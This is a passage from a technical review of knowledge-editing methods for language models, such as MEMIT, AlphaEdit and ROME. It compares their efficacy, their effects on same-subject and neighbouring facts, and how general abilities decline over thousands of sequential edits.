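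The random keys make a better control because they add a similar amount of penalty in realistic directions. If the history term worked only by discouraging directions that subjects' names have in common, random keys would reproduce the whole benefit. They reproduced part of the reduction in weight change, so some of the effect does seem to come from discouraging these shared directions. The lower efficacy is weaker evidence than it appears, because Liu and colleagues measure efficacy on edits made throughout the run, which random keys can't protect.

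To test whether a model's general abilities depend on the specific history, one would tune λ_C or the number of random keys until the total weight change matched the history version's, then compare MMLU scores.

### AlphaEdit and MEMIT on equal terms

If a history term can make this much difference, AlphaEdit's published advantage might exist only because MEMIT lacked one. Fang and colleagues leave unclear whether the MEMIT they tested had one. Their formula for MEMIT in sequential editing includes the keys of earlier edits, but they say they ran the baselines with the original code, and the formula in the MEMIT paper has no such term.

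Their MEMIT results look like those of a MEMIT without history. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, their baseline had an efficacy of 34.62 after 2,000 edits. When Liu and colleagues added a history term to MEMIT, its efficacy on an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was still 97.0 after 5,000 edits, made one at a time. Yang and colleagues report a similarly weak baseline. After their MEMIT made 975 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned Llama, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 48.00% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' test of MEMIT with history, the new answer was the model's top prediction in 87.1% of cases after 5,000 edits. The setups differ in batch size and prompt format, so this evidence is strong but circumstantial.

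Liu and colleagues' main experiments are a fairer comparison because both MEMIT and AlphaEdit include the history term. In these results, unlike in the leakage plots, the plain name "AlphaEdit" refers to the version with history. The table gives efficacy for edits made one at a time.

| Dataset and edits | Editor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 300 | MEMIT | 99.3 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
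| | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| CounterFact, 5,000 | MEMIT | 87.1 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| zsRE, 5,000 | MEMIT | 97.0 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.2 | 89.1 | 96.5 |
| zsRE, 10,000 | MEMIT | 93.2 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

At 300 edits, AlphaEdit and MEMIT had similar efficacy. On Llama, AlphaEdit generalized better to paraphrases (71.5 against 61.0) but had slightly lower specificity (19.4 against 21.5). Over thousands of edits, MEMIT was much more durable on Llama and Qwen, and AlphaEdit was more durable on GPT-J. The advantage that Fang and colleagues found for AlphaEdit on Llama therefore disappears when MEMIT has a history term, at least over runs this long.

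The results for GPT-J mean we can't conclude that the projection is unhelpful in general. The right threshold and ridge strength for AlphaEdit depend on the scale of a model's keys, so the usual values may suit GPT-J better than the other two models. Liu and colleagues used a ridge strength of 10 and didn't tune AlphaEdit separately for each model in this comparison.

AlphaEdit's collapse on Llama also needn't contradict the good results that Fang and colleagues report. They made 2,000 edits in 20 updates, whereas 5,000 single edits take 5,000 updates, and each update may leak or damage the keys that the next one uses.

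Fang and colleagues tried to isolate the projection's effect by adding it to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE, an editor that limits how strongly updates can distort the weight matrix. They report average gains of 28.24% in editing and 42.65% in general ability. But in their derivation, they also drop the covariance penalty and add a ridge penalty when they introduce the projection. If the modified editors followed this derivation, the gains reflect the combined effect of all three changes.

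Sugawara and Okada used each editor to make 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL in one batch, so there were no earlier edits for a history term to protect. Specificity was practically identical, at 64.43 for AlphaEdit and 64.42 for MEMIT, but efficacy was 97.08 for AlphaEdit and 90.80 for MEMIT. AlphaEdit thus wrote more of the new facts with the same measured harm to neighbouring ones, and the history term can't explain the difference.

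The advantage comes from replacing the covariance penalty with a projection and a flat ridge penalty, but this experiment can't separate their effects. Sugawara and Okada also tested MEMIT only at the standard λ_C of 20,000, and a lower value would probably raise its efficacy and lower its specificity. A full comparison would vary λ_C for MEMIT and λ_R for AlphaEdit, with and without the projection P.

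## Why do other facts about the edited subject still change?

An edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris should not change the year it was built. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often change other facts about the edited subject, even when they barely affect similar subjects. This happens because they take the key from the end of the subject's name, where it can be the same for every question about the subject.

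### One key for every question

The prompts "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in" give the edited matrix the same key k at "Needle", because a left-to-right model computes that key without using the words that follow. Any update Δ therefore adds the same vector Δk to the matrix's output at "Needle" in both prompts. This also holds for edits to several layers, because the first edited layer's output at "Needle" is the same in both prompts, so the next layer also receives identical keys.

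A constraint on Δ can only reduce the intended change and the side effect together. When MEMIT or AlphaEdit writes less than the full r, the edit disturbs the year of construction less, but it also shifts the subject's location toward Paris less, by the same factor.

The prompts differ only after the name. At the final "in", attention draws on the vectors at "Needle", and the words in between influence what it takes from them. The edit preserves the year if r affects the model's answer about location but not its answer about construction. Whether it does so depends on the target value v*. Suppose again that predicting "Paris" requires 0.8δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ = 1, and that the model's answer about the year depends on δ₂. The shortest offset, (0.8, 0.6), affects that answer, while the longer offset (1.25, 0) doesn't. Of the three protections, only ROME's KL term acts on v*, and it would favour the second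 offset only if δ₂ also affected the one prediction that the term compares.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, suggest that weight constraints derived from broad text samples such as Wikitext are too coarse to protect other facts about the edited subject. They sampled 1,000 edits and paired each with one fact about the same subject and one unrelated fact. On Llama-3-8B, the editors they tested, including ROME and AlphaEdit, preserved the same-subject facts noticeably less well than the unrelated ones.

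But adding text about the Space Needle to the sample wouldn't solve the problem, because it would add k* itself to the preserved keys. If k* gets an extra weight w in the covariance, then, with s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k* as before,

(C + w k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹k* = C⁻¹k* / (1 + ws).

No method can both preserve the output for k* and change it. If k* is added to the preserved keys, the direction of u stays the same, so ROME makes the same update. MEMIT applies less of the edit. AlphaEdit may treat the direction of k* as one that the preserved keys use and remove it from the update, which would prevent the edit.

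Zhang and colleagues' editor, DiKE, instead constrains the value. It trains a module to split the subject's representation into a part related to the edited fact and a part that isn't, then searches for a change to only the related part. Zhang and colleagues report that this preserves other facts about the subject substantially better.

### The same edits, tested on two kinds of fact

The clearest test compares how the same edits affect other facts about the edited subject and facts about other subjects. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added facts about the edited subject to CounterFact and checked whether the correct answer remained more likely than the newly inserted object. The unedited model scores 100 because they chose only facts it already predicted correctly. Each edit started from a fresh model, so earlier edits couldn't have caused any of the changes.

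The table gives the paper's results for GPT-J. RETS, the editor the paper proposes, takes the key at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the relation.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| MEND | 96.8 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 99.2 |
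| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| RETS without subject constraint | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

ROME lost 4.3 points on facts about similar subjects and 51.5 points on other facts about the edited subject. Its same-subject score was 41.1 on GPT-2 XL and 53.6 on Llama-2. The same-subject baseline of 100 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a disturbance can only lower a perfect score but can also correct some wrong answers about similar subjects, though this can hardly explain such a large difference.

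The test can also miss damage. In one example, ROME changed footballer Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, and the model then named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona. The club prompt would still pass the test if "FC Barcelona" remained more likely than "Chinese".

The two RETS rows also support the shared-key argument. At the end of the prompt, questions about different relations have different keys, and other facts about the subject mostly survive. But questions about the same relation for different subjects have similar keys, so without further protection the edit spreads to similar subjects, whose score falls to 23.7. The full version of RETS adds the keys of such prompts to the covariance, which raises the score to 65.5 without lowering efficacy. A covariance penalty can therefore protect facts whose keys are close to the edited fact's key, as long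 as the keys aren't identical.

RETS, which moves the key, generalizes to fewer paraphrases than ROME and produces less fluent text, with a fluency score of 542.4 compared with 620.5 for ROME. Constrained fine-tuning and MEND also preserved most facts about the subject, but their edits generalized to only about half of the paraphrases. They may have preserved more facts partly because they changed less about the subject.

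### What RippleEdits measures

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes the other facts it should and leaves the rest unchanged. Its relation specificity test checks whether facts about the edited subject stay the same when they don't depend on the edited relation. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is.

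To create these tests, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on which others. They took the subject's remaining facts from the database Wikidata, limited to 54 relations for which they had written prompts. They scored only successful edits, and only facts the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the unedited model again scores 100. The model has to name the right answer within 20 generated tokens, which is stricter than comparing the probabilities of two answers.

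Relation specificity was 39.4 with ROME and 39.9 with MEMIT for edits to randomly chosen facts in GPT-J. With ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it was 38.9, but 20.6 when the edits were about popular subjects.

Not all of this loss comes from changing weights. Cohen and colleagues also stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and left the weights alone. LLaMA then scored 69.6 on the random facts, much better than 38.9 but still 30 points below the baseline. This isn't a clean control, because an extra sentence can distract a model or make it decline to answer. But it suggests that some failures on a strict generation test have causes unrelated to keys.

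MEND scored 34.4 on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of edits, slightly below ROME's 37.6. Editors that don't read a key at the subject's last token can therefore also damage other facts about the subject, though in other ways. The shared-key argument explains why a better weight constraint can't prevent the damage in editors that do read a key there.

The argument applies less exactly to some RippleEdits prompts because they put the relation first, as in "The date of birth of Prince is". The model has already processed "date of birth" when it reaches "Prince", so the key can differ from the one in "Prince was born in". An editing method could in principle use that difference to change one fact without changing the other.

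An experiment in *Relation Also Knows* suggests that the relation has little influence on the model's answer through the subject's last token. The researchers added noise to the relation's words, then restored the MLP output at one position at a time. In GPT-J, restoring it at the last relation token raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 3.15 percentage points per layer, compared with 0.04 at the last subject token. The 0.04 is low partly because the noise can't affect the subject's tokens when the relation comes after the subject.

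### AlphaEdit after 1,000 edits

Yang and colleagues compared editors by applying 1,000 edits from the random part of RippleEdits to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in batches of 100. They measured specificity as the share of prompts for which the correct answer remained more likely than the new object.

| Editor | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 6.90 | 82.55 |
| ROME | 42.60 | 67.30 |
| MEMIT | 48.40 | 69.85 |
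| AnyEdit | 50.80 | 82.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.10 | 63.79 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.70 | 33.39 |
| FisherEdit | 97.30 | 42.28 |

AlphaEdit wrote nearly all the new facts but had the lowest specificity of any editor in the comparison. On CounterFact, whose prompts concern similar subjects, its specificity on the same model was 72.76. The pattern was similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where its specificity was 45.67 on RippleEdits and 76.91 on CounterFact. The two datasets differ in more than the subjects of their test prompts, so the size of this gap is less reliable than the size of the gap in *Relation Also Knows*, which tested both kinds of fact after the same edits.

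A score of 33.39 means that the new object was more likely than the correct answer on about two thirds of the prompts. If the edits had only scrambled what the model stored about each subject, that share would have been about half. The target value seems to make "Paris" a likely answer to many questions about the Space Needle, including some for which a city makes no sense. *Relation Also Knows* describes the same kind of spread. When ROME changed the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to Britain, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also became related to Britain.

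Yang and colleagues don't report a specificity score for the unedited model. RLEdit's score of 82.55 is a rough substitute, because RLEdit made only 6.90% of the edits. If the unedited model would score about the same, AlphaEdit lowered specificity by around 49 points.

ROME and MEMIT appear to protect the subject's other facts much better, but over half of their edits had failed by the end of the run. If an edit fails on its own prompt, the new object is unlikely to replace the correct answer on other prompts. In *Relation Also Knows*, where ROME's single edits almost always succeeded, its same-subject scores were between 41 and 54. Failed edits don't fully explain high specificity, though, because AnyEdit's specificity was almost 13 points higher than MEMIT's, although the two had similar efficacy.

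FisherEdit's lead of nearly nine points over AlphaEdit doesn't necessarily show that a weight constraint can protect these facts, because FisherEdit in effect modifies the target value. Unlike covariance and projection, its penalty differs from one weight to the next, including between weights that feed different outputs of the layer. It can therefore write a larger share of some entries of r than of others, which changes the direction of what the edit adds for k*. The lead could also be because FisherEdit accumulates less damage from the other 999 edits, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

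### Several new facts about one subject

If all facts about a subject share a key, a second edit to that subject should risk damaging the first. CounterFact rarely tests this because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 possible edits each.

They ran sequences of edits in which the first and last were about either the same subject or different ones, and repeated each test 30 times with different examples. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT), the first edit scored much lower when the last one was about the same subject. In a separate test on GPT-J, they made two edits with MEMIT. When both were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often.

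The damage was mostly limited to the edited subjects. When Duan and colleagues increased the number of edits per subject from one to three while keeping the total number of edits fixed, efficacy and generalization fell, but specificity on other subjects hardly changed.

The second edit doesn't necessarily erase the first. Its search starts from the value that the first edit wrote and adds an offset, so the first new fact can survive if the offset doesn't affect it. But the search's objective doesn't include that fact, so the Space Needle's new location gets no more protection than any other fact about the building, such as its year of construction.

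Edits to several facts about the same subject conflict when MEMIT writes them in one batch. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) tested 100 edits to a single subject, John Smith, and then the same relations and objects with a different subject for each edit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy was 0.38 with one subject and 0.99 with different subjects. On GPT-J, the figures were 0.27 and 1.00. With one subject, MEMIT writes a value near the average of the 100 targets, so each target contributes only a hundredth of it. Constrained fine-tuning, which has no such conflict, did about equally well with one subject and with many.

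Dong and colleagues then changed only the search for the target value. They searched for one value that makes all 100 new facts likely, instead of a separate value for each fact, and wrote it with MEMIT's usual formula. Efficacy rose from 0.38 to 0.71 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.27 to 0.51 on GPT-J.

This is good evidence that the target value is the right place to protect a subject's other facts. One vector can control the answers to dozens of questions about John Smith, even though they all share a key. An editor could preserve old answers in the same way, by adding the Space Needle's height, architect and year of construction to the objective alongside its new location. However, the efficacy of 0.71 suggests that a single value may not be able to satisfy every requirement at once, and an editor can only include facts that someone has thought to list.

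### Which changes are wanted?

Some other facts about the subject should change after an edit. If the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also place it in France. One could therefore argue that low same-subject scores partly reflect sensible updates.

The relation specificity test in RippleEdits largely avoids this problem by excluding relations that depend on the edited one. A separate test, logical generalization, measures whether facts that follow from the edit change as they should. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 on logical generalization and 37.6 on relation specificity, while MEMIT scored 29.0 and 39.1. If the models were working out the consequences of each edit, the first scores should be high. Instead, most of the facts that should have changed didn't change correctly, and most of those that should have stayed the same were lost. (Some logical consequences concern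 the new object rather than the subject, so an edit to the subject's key can't be expected to produce them.)

The objection is stronger in individual cases. Cohen and colleagues count Messi's country of residence among the facts that may change when he joins another team, though a footballer can change clubs without moving abroad. The edit that made Messi a native speaker of Chinese didn't logically require him to play in Shanghai, but a Chinese club is a reasonable guess for a footballer whose first language is Chinese. A hand-written list of dependent relations can't settle such cases because it applies the same rule to every subject.

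The same difficulty arises for any protection that acts on the target value. If the objective preserved every existing answer about the Space Needle, an edit that moved the tower to Paris would leave its country as the United States. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes separate lines of research on suppressing harmful side effects and on strengthening beneficial ones, but when facts share a key, a single vector has to do both.

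## How much do neighbouring facts and general abilities suffer?

A single edit harms facts about similar subjects much less than it harms other facts about the edited subject. But the harm builds up over many edits, and also depends on whether the editor writes them in one update or in many. Researchers usually measure harm to facts about similar subjects with CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, though even unedited models get some of them wrong.

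Errors in the dataset are one reason for that. Fang and colleagues print a record for an edit that changes the country of Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland. Most of its neighbourhood prompts concern places in Mexico, such as Guadalajara and Cancún, but one concerns the location of the 1960 Summer Olympics, which took place in Rome, and another is just "Spanish, in". The model passes each prompt if it rates "Mexico" as more likely than "Poland".

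### One edit

For the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues measured specificity on CounterFact after single edits:

| Model | Unedited | ROME | Unconstrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 75.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J | 83.0 | 78.9 | 10.3 |

Each record has ten neighbourhood prompts, so ROME's loss of 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL amounts to about one prompt for every four edits. Its loss in GPT-J amounts to about two prompts for every five edits.

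Fine-tuning made the model apply the new answer to neighbouring facts too. When it was edited to place Acolman in Poland, it tended to place neighbours such as Guadalajara there as well. The score of 10.3 means that the model preferred the new object to the correct answer on about nine prompts out of ten. If it had only forgotten where Guadalajara is, it would have chosen "Mexico" over "Poland" about half the time.

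### Ten thousand edits in one batch

For the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. MEMIT wrote them all in one batch, while ROME wrote them one after another.

| GPT-J | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
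| MEND | 15.7 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |

Fluency measures the variety of short word sequences in generated text, so it falls when a model repeats itself. Consistency measures how closely the text resembles a Wikipedia article that fits the new fact. A seriously damaged model can still score well on fluency. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J's fluency score was still fairly high, although its text had almost nothing in common with the Wikipedia articles.

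MEMIT's specificity fell by 9.8 points in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, which has more than three times as many parameters, specificity fell by 10.8 points, from 81.6 to 70.8. On zsRE, whose specificity questions concern unrelated facts, GPT-J's score fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6.

The loss of 9.8 points is only 2.4 times the loss from a single ROME edit to GPT-J, even though Guadalajara's key has received changes from 10,000 edits, including the one to Acolman. If distant edits did as much harm as close ones, almost none of the original score would remain. Most of the damage to a neighbour therefore seems to come from the few edits whose keys lie near its own, which is consistent with the long tail of key overlaps.

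Some relations were harder to edit cleanly than others. Meng and colleagues tested 27 relations with at least 300 edits each. For the sport an athlete plays and the company that owns a product, MEMIT could generalize to paraphrases only with some loss of specificity. When they mixed two relations in batches of up to 700 edits, the scores were close to the average of those for each relation edited alone, so the variety of facts in a batch seems to matter little.

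### Two thousand edits in twenty batches

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model, 100 at a time, without resetting the weights between batches. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit runs with the official code. Each cell in the table gives efficacy, then specificity.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.85 / 89.48 | 16.22 / 83.11 | 22.23 / 78.53 |
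| ROME | 64.40 / 49.44 | 57.50 / 52.05 | 54.60 / 52.68 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 / 51.56 | 98.55 / 63.64 | 94.70 / 60.50 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 / 67.88 | 99.75 / 75.48 | 99.50 / 66.39 |
| AlphaEdit, repeated | 99.25 / 68.96 | 99.80 / 75.70 | 99.50 / 66.05 |

The repeated runs came within about one point of the original specificity scores. (In their own tests of the unedited models, Suresh and Hariharan measured 83.41 for GPT-J and 78.05 for GPT-2 XL, so the baselines agree too.)

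AlphaEdit protected neighbours better than ROME and MEMIT in all three models, but its losses were still large. On Llama, specificity fell by 21.6 points, or about two of the ten neighbourhood prompts in an average record. The loss was 12.1 points on GPT-2 XL and 7.6 on GPT-J.

MEMIT probably had no history term in these runs, so the scores can't show how much of AlphaEdit's lead comes from the projection. The same applies to the similar gap in Yang and colleagues' FisherEdit results.

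MEMIT's loss of specificity on GPT-J also depended heavily on how the edits were scheduled. Specificity fell 9.8 points after 10,000 edits in one batch, but 19.5 points after 2,000 edits in twenty batches. The twenty batches did more damage even though each update protected old keys more strongly. Both papers give a covariance weight of 15,000 for GPT-J, so old keys outweighed each batch of 100 edits by 150 to 1, but outweighed the batch of 10,000 by only 1.5 to 1.

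This comparison is between two papers, whose samples and code may differ. But it is consistent with the mathematics, since MEMIT penalises each change relative to the current weights and doesn't limit the total change. Anyone who can wait and make all the edits at once may gain as much as they would by changing the constraint.

### Why neighbours change despite the guarantee

According to AlphaEdit's proof, an edit leaves the layer's output unchanged for every preserved key. A drop of 21.6 points is consistent with the proof because the method protects the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and a neighbour's key can lie largely outside them.

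This is true even if the neighbour appears in the text sample. Suppose "Guadalajara" accounts for one token in a million, and its key has a squared component of 10 along a direction that hardly any other text uses. The name adds 0.00001 to that direction's eigenvalue, which is 2,000 times below the threshold of 0.02. AlphaEdit therefore lets edits change the weights along that direction, although Guadalajara's key is one of the keys it is meant to preserve. If AlphaEdit used an exact null space, a single appearance in the sample would protect the key.

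If Acolman's key uses the same direction, the edit changes Guadalajara's output too, as happens to the second observation tower in the two-dimensional example. CounterFact's neighbours are likely to be affected this way because Meng and colleagues chose them for their similarity to the edited subject.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by cutting the sample in steps to a tenth of its original size. On Llama, specificity fell from 67.88 to 56.12, while efficacy fell only from 98.90 to 95.21. Specificity also fell from 66.39 to 58.14 on GPT-2 XL and from 75.48 to 68.04 on GPT-J. They conclude that protecting neighbouring facts requires a large sample.

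A larger sample plausibly helps, but it is unclear why the effect is so large. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on the instruction-tuned Llama, the projection removed only the few dozen most heavily used directions, and a tenth of the text should be enough to find nearly all of them. Some of the numbers may also be copying errors. For both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the generalization and specificity scores at 20% of the sample match those at 10% to two decimal places.

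Fang and colleagues also tested whether AlphaEdit preserves existing knowledge by recording the model's hidden states on 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits and plotting them in two dimensions. The distribution of points hardly moved with AlphaEdit but shifted clearly with the other editors. This is evidence against widespread damage, but it is little evidence about neighbouring facts. If an edit moved Guadalajara's hidden state in among those of Polish cities, the overall distribution would look much the same.

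### What a specificity score can hide

An edit that fails can still score high on specificity. In the test with 10,000 edits, MEND's specificity was 83.0, nearly the same as the unedited GPT-J's, because MEND had left the model almost unchanged. Its efficacy was only 15.7, so it had also failed to insert the new facts.

A broken model tends to score about 50, not zero, on tests that compare two answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, GPT-J scored 50.2 for efficacy, 50.4 for generalization and 50.2 for specificity. The MEMIT paper also combines these three into a single score, their harmonic mean, which was higher for this ruined model (50.3) than for the unedited GPT-J (22.4).

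Adding efficacy and specificity makes both failures easier to spot, because the two tests use the same pair of answers in opposite roles. The edit to Acolman succeeds if "Poland" beats "Mexico", and the prompt about Guadalajara passes if "Mexico" beats "Poland". A model that treats the two places alike therefore passes one test and fails the other, so its two scores add up to about 100. This applies to an unedited model, to one that has moved every Mexican town to Poland, and to one that guesses. The quantity

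efficacy + specificity − 100

measures how well the model separates the edited subject from its neighbours. It is near 0 if the model doesn't separate them at all, and 100 if every edit works and every neighbour is right.

| Edits and model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in batches, Llama-3-8B | 13.8 | 17.2 | 66.8 |
| 2,000 in batches, GPT-J | 9.6 | 62.2 | 75.2 |
| 2,000 in batches, GPT-2 XL | 7.3 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
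| 10,000, GPT-J | 0.4 | 72.6 | – |

By this measure, ROME was close to useless after 2,000 edits in every model, and so was MEMIT on Llama. On the two GPT models, MEMIT was only about 11 to 13 points behind AlphaEdit. The measure can also miss damage. Fine-tuning with weight decay scored 46.3 after 10,000 edits, although its low fluency shows that the model could no longer write normal text.

Specificity checks a neighbouring fact against only one wrong answer, so it can miss more errors as a run gets longer. For example, another edit in the same run might move a different Mexican town to Brazil and cause the model to place Guadalajara there too.

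Papers also use the name "specificity" for different tests. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues count a CounterFact prompt as correct only if the right answer is the model's top prediction. Unedited models score about 14 on this test, because a prompt like "Guadalajara is located in" has many natural continuations, such as "the". After 300 edits to Llama, AlphaEdit scores 19.4 and MEMIT 21.5. Both are above the unedited score, though far below the 67.88 that Fang and colleagues report on a different test after 2,000 edits. Perhaps hundreds of edits whose answers are short names make the model more likely to answer with a name.

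zsRE scores can rise in the same way. Fang and colleagues define zsRE specificity as the share of predictions that match the model's original output. By that definition, every unedited model would score 100, but they list 31.89 for Llama, so the number they report must be accuracy. When Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from 37.23 to 46.26. That may be welcome, but it is still a large change in behaviour on questions that the edits should have left alone.

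### Up to 10,000 successive edits

Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 and report these CounterFact scores for AlphaEdit, again with efficacy first and specificity second:

| Edits | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.80 / 89.48 | 11.20 / 87.14 | 15.70 / 83.41 | 22.10 / 78.05 |
| 2,000 | 99.25 / 68.96 | 97.45 / 66.46 | 99.80 / 75.70 | 99.50 / 66.05 |
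| 5,000 | 49.02 / 49.49 | 48.24 / 46.72 | 48.28 / 51.41 | 49.22 / 51.31 |
| 10,000 | 69.35 / 52.86 | 47.51 / 44.86 | 97.83 / 62.18 | 48.48 / 51.84 |

AlphaEdit reportedly stays stable up to 3,000 edits and degrades after about 5,000, possibly because the edits have used up the null space. The general conclusion is probably right, but there are good reasons to distrust the scores at 5,000 edits.

According to these scores, GPT-J did no better than chance after 5,000 edits but could recall nearly all of its 10,000 new facts by the end. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain the recovery and say it may be an error in the evaluation. There is no reason to expect later edits to repair earlier ones. AlphaEdit's history term works against repair, because it penalizes any change to the output for earlier keys, even if that output has become wrong.

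Llama-3-8B's scores at 5,000 edits also conflict with its results on other tests. After the same number of edits, it had an F1 score of 0.86 on judging the sentiment of film reviews and 0.61 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. A model with those scores should choose between "Mexico" and "Poland" better than chance.

*BetaEdit* reports that AlphaEdit made 5,000 single edits to GPT-J without a collapse, but collapsed on Llama. GPT-J's specificity therefore probably fell steadily, from 75.70 at 2,000 edits to about 62 at 10,000. Llama's collapse is probably real, although its timing may depend on the number of updates.

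Even on GPT-J, AlphaEdit's specificity after 10,000 successive edits was 11.5 points lower than MEMIT's after 10,000 edits in one batch. The two had almost the same efficacy (97.83 for AlphaEdit and 98.9 for MEMIT), so weaker edits don't explain MEMIT's higher specificity.

### General abilities

Fang and colleagues tested edited versions of Llama-3-8B on six language tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection, grammar and MMLU. AlphaEdit's scores stayed close to the unedited model's through 3,000 edits, including at half the batch size. The other methods' scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits.

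Suresh and Hariharan ran the same tasks every 1,000 edits up to 10,000, and added BoolQ, HellaSwag and XSTest. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage. XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless requests that only sound unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
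| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Suresh and Hariharan describe a gradual decline on the original six tasks, including MMLU, but a sharp one on BoolQ and XSTest, where most of the loss came between 5,000 and 6,000 edits.

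These scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of a model that always gives the same answer. For each possible answer, F1 balances how often the model is right when it gives that answer against how often it gives that answer when it should. If a test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions and the model always says "yes", its F1 is 0.67 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which average 0.33. With four possible answers, as on MMLU and HellaSwag, the same calculation gives 0.10.

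If the reported scores are averages of this kind, Llama-3-8B ended up treating every request in XSTest alike. We can't tell from the score whether it refused them all, answered them all or wrote nonsense. The model's BoolQ score of 0.08 is far below 0.33, perhaps because it often answered neither "yes" nor "no".

The floors also limit what we can conclude about the other models. After an initial drop on XSTest, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 0.33. Suresh and Hariharan describe them as almost perfectly stable from then on, but their scores probably couldn't fall any further. On HellaSwag, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B all scored 0.09 before any editing, so the test couldn't detect damage to them. A higher score doesn't always mean a model has improved, either. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3-8B rose from 0.28 before editing to 0.48 after 10,000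 edits, while it was failing nearly everything else.

Llama-3.2-3B is the most worrying case. After 1,000 edits, its MMLU score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.16 and its sentiment score from 0.85 to 0.33. After 2,000, its BoolQ score had fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. Yet its CounterFact scores at 2,000 edits (97.45 for efficacy and 66.46 for specificity) were almost as good as those of Llama-3-8B, which had kept its general abilities. The difference in general abilities would not be apparent from the editing scores alone.

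GPT-2 XL was also unstable early on. Its BoolQ score fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after 1,000 edits, then returned to about 0.58 and stayed there. GPT-J was the steadiest, though its sentiment score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 over the run. The claim of stability up to 3,000 edits therefore holds for Llama-3-8B and roughly for GPT-J, but not for the other two models.

These long runs include only AlphaEdit, so they can't show whether MEMIT would have done better or worse. Fang and colleagues' comparison includes MEMIT, but apparently without a history term. That term made a large difference to MMLU scores in Liu and colleagues' tests.

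The effect on generated text remains unclear. Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit kept Llama-3-8B fluent and raised its consistency score from 24.14 to 32.40. Suresh and Hariharan measured consistency scores of 3.55 before editing and 3.44 after. They suspect a bug in the code's text-generation function, which may mishandle prompts of different lengths in the same batch. Replacing the function brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Either a second bug remains, or AlphaEdit does damage that doesn't show up in efficacy and specificity scores.

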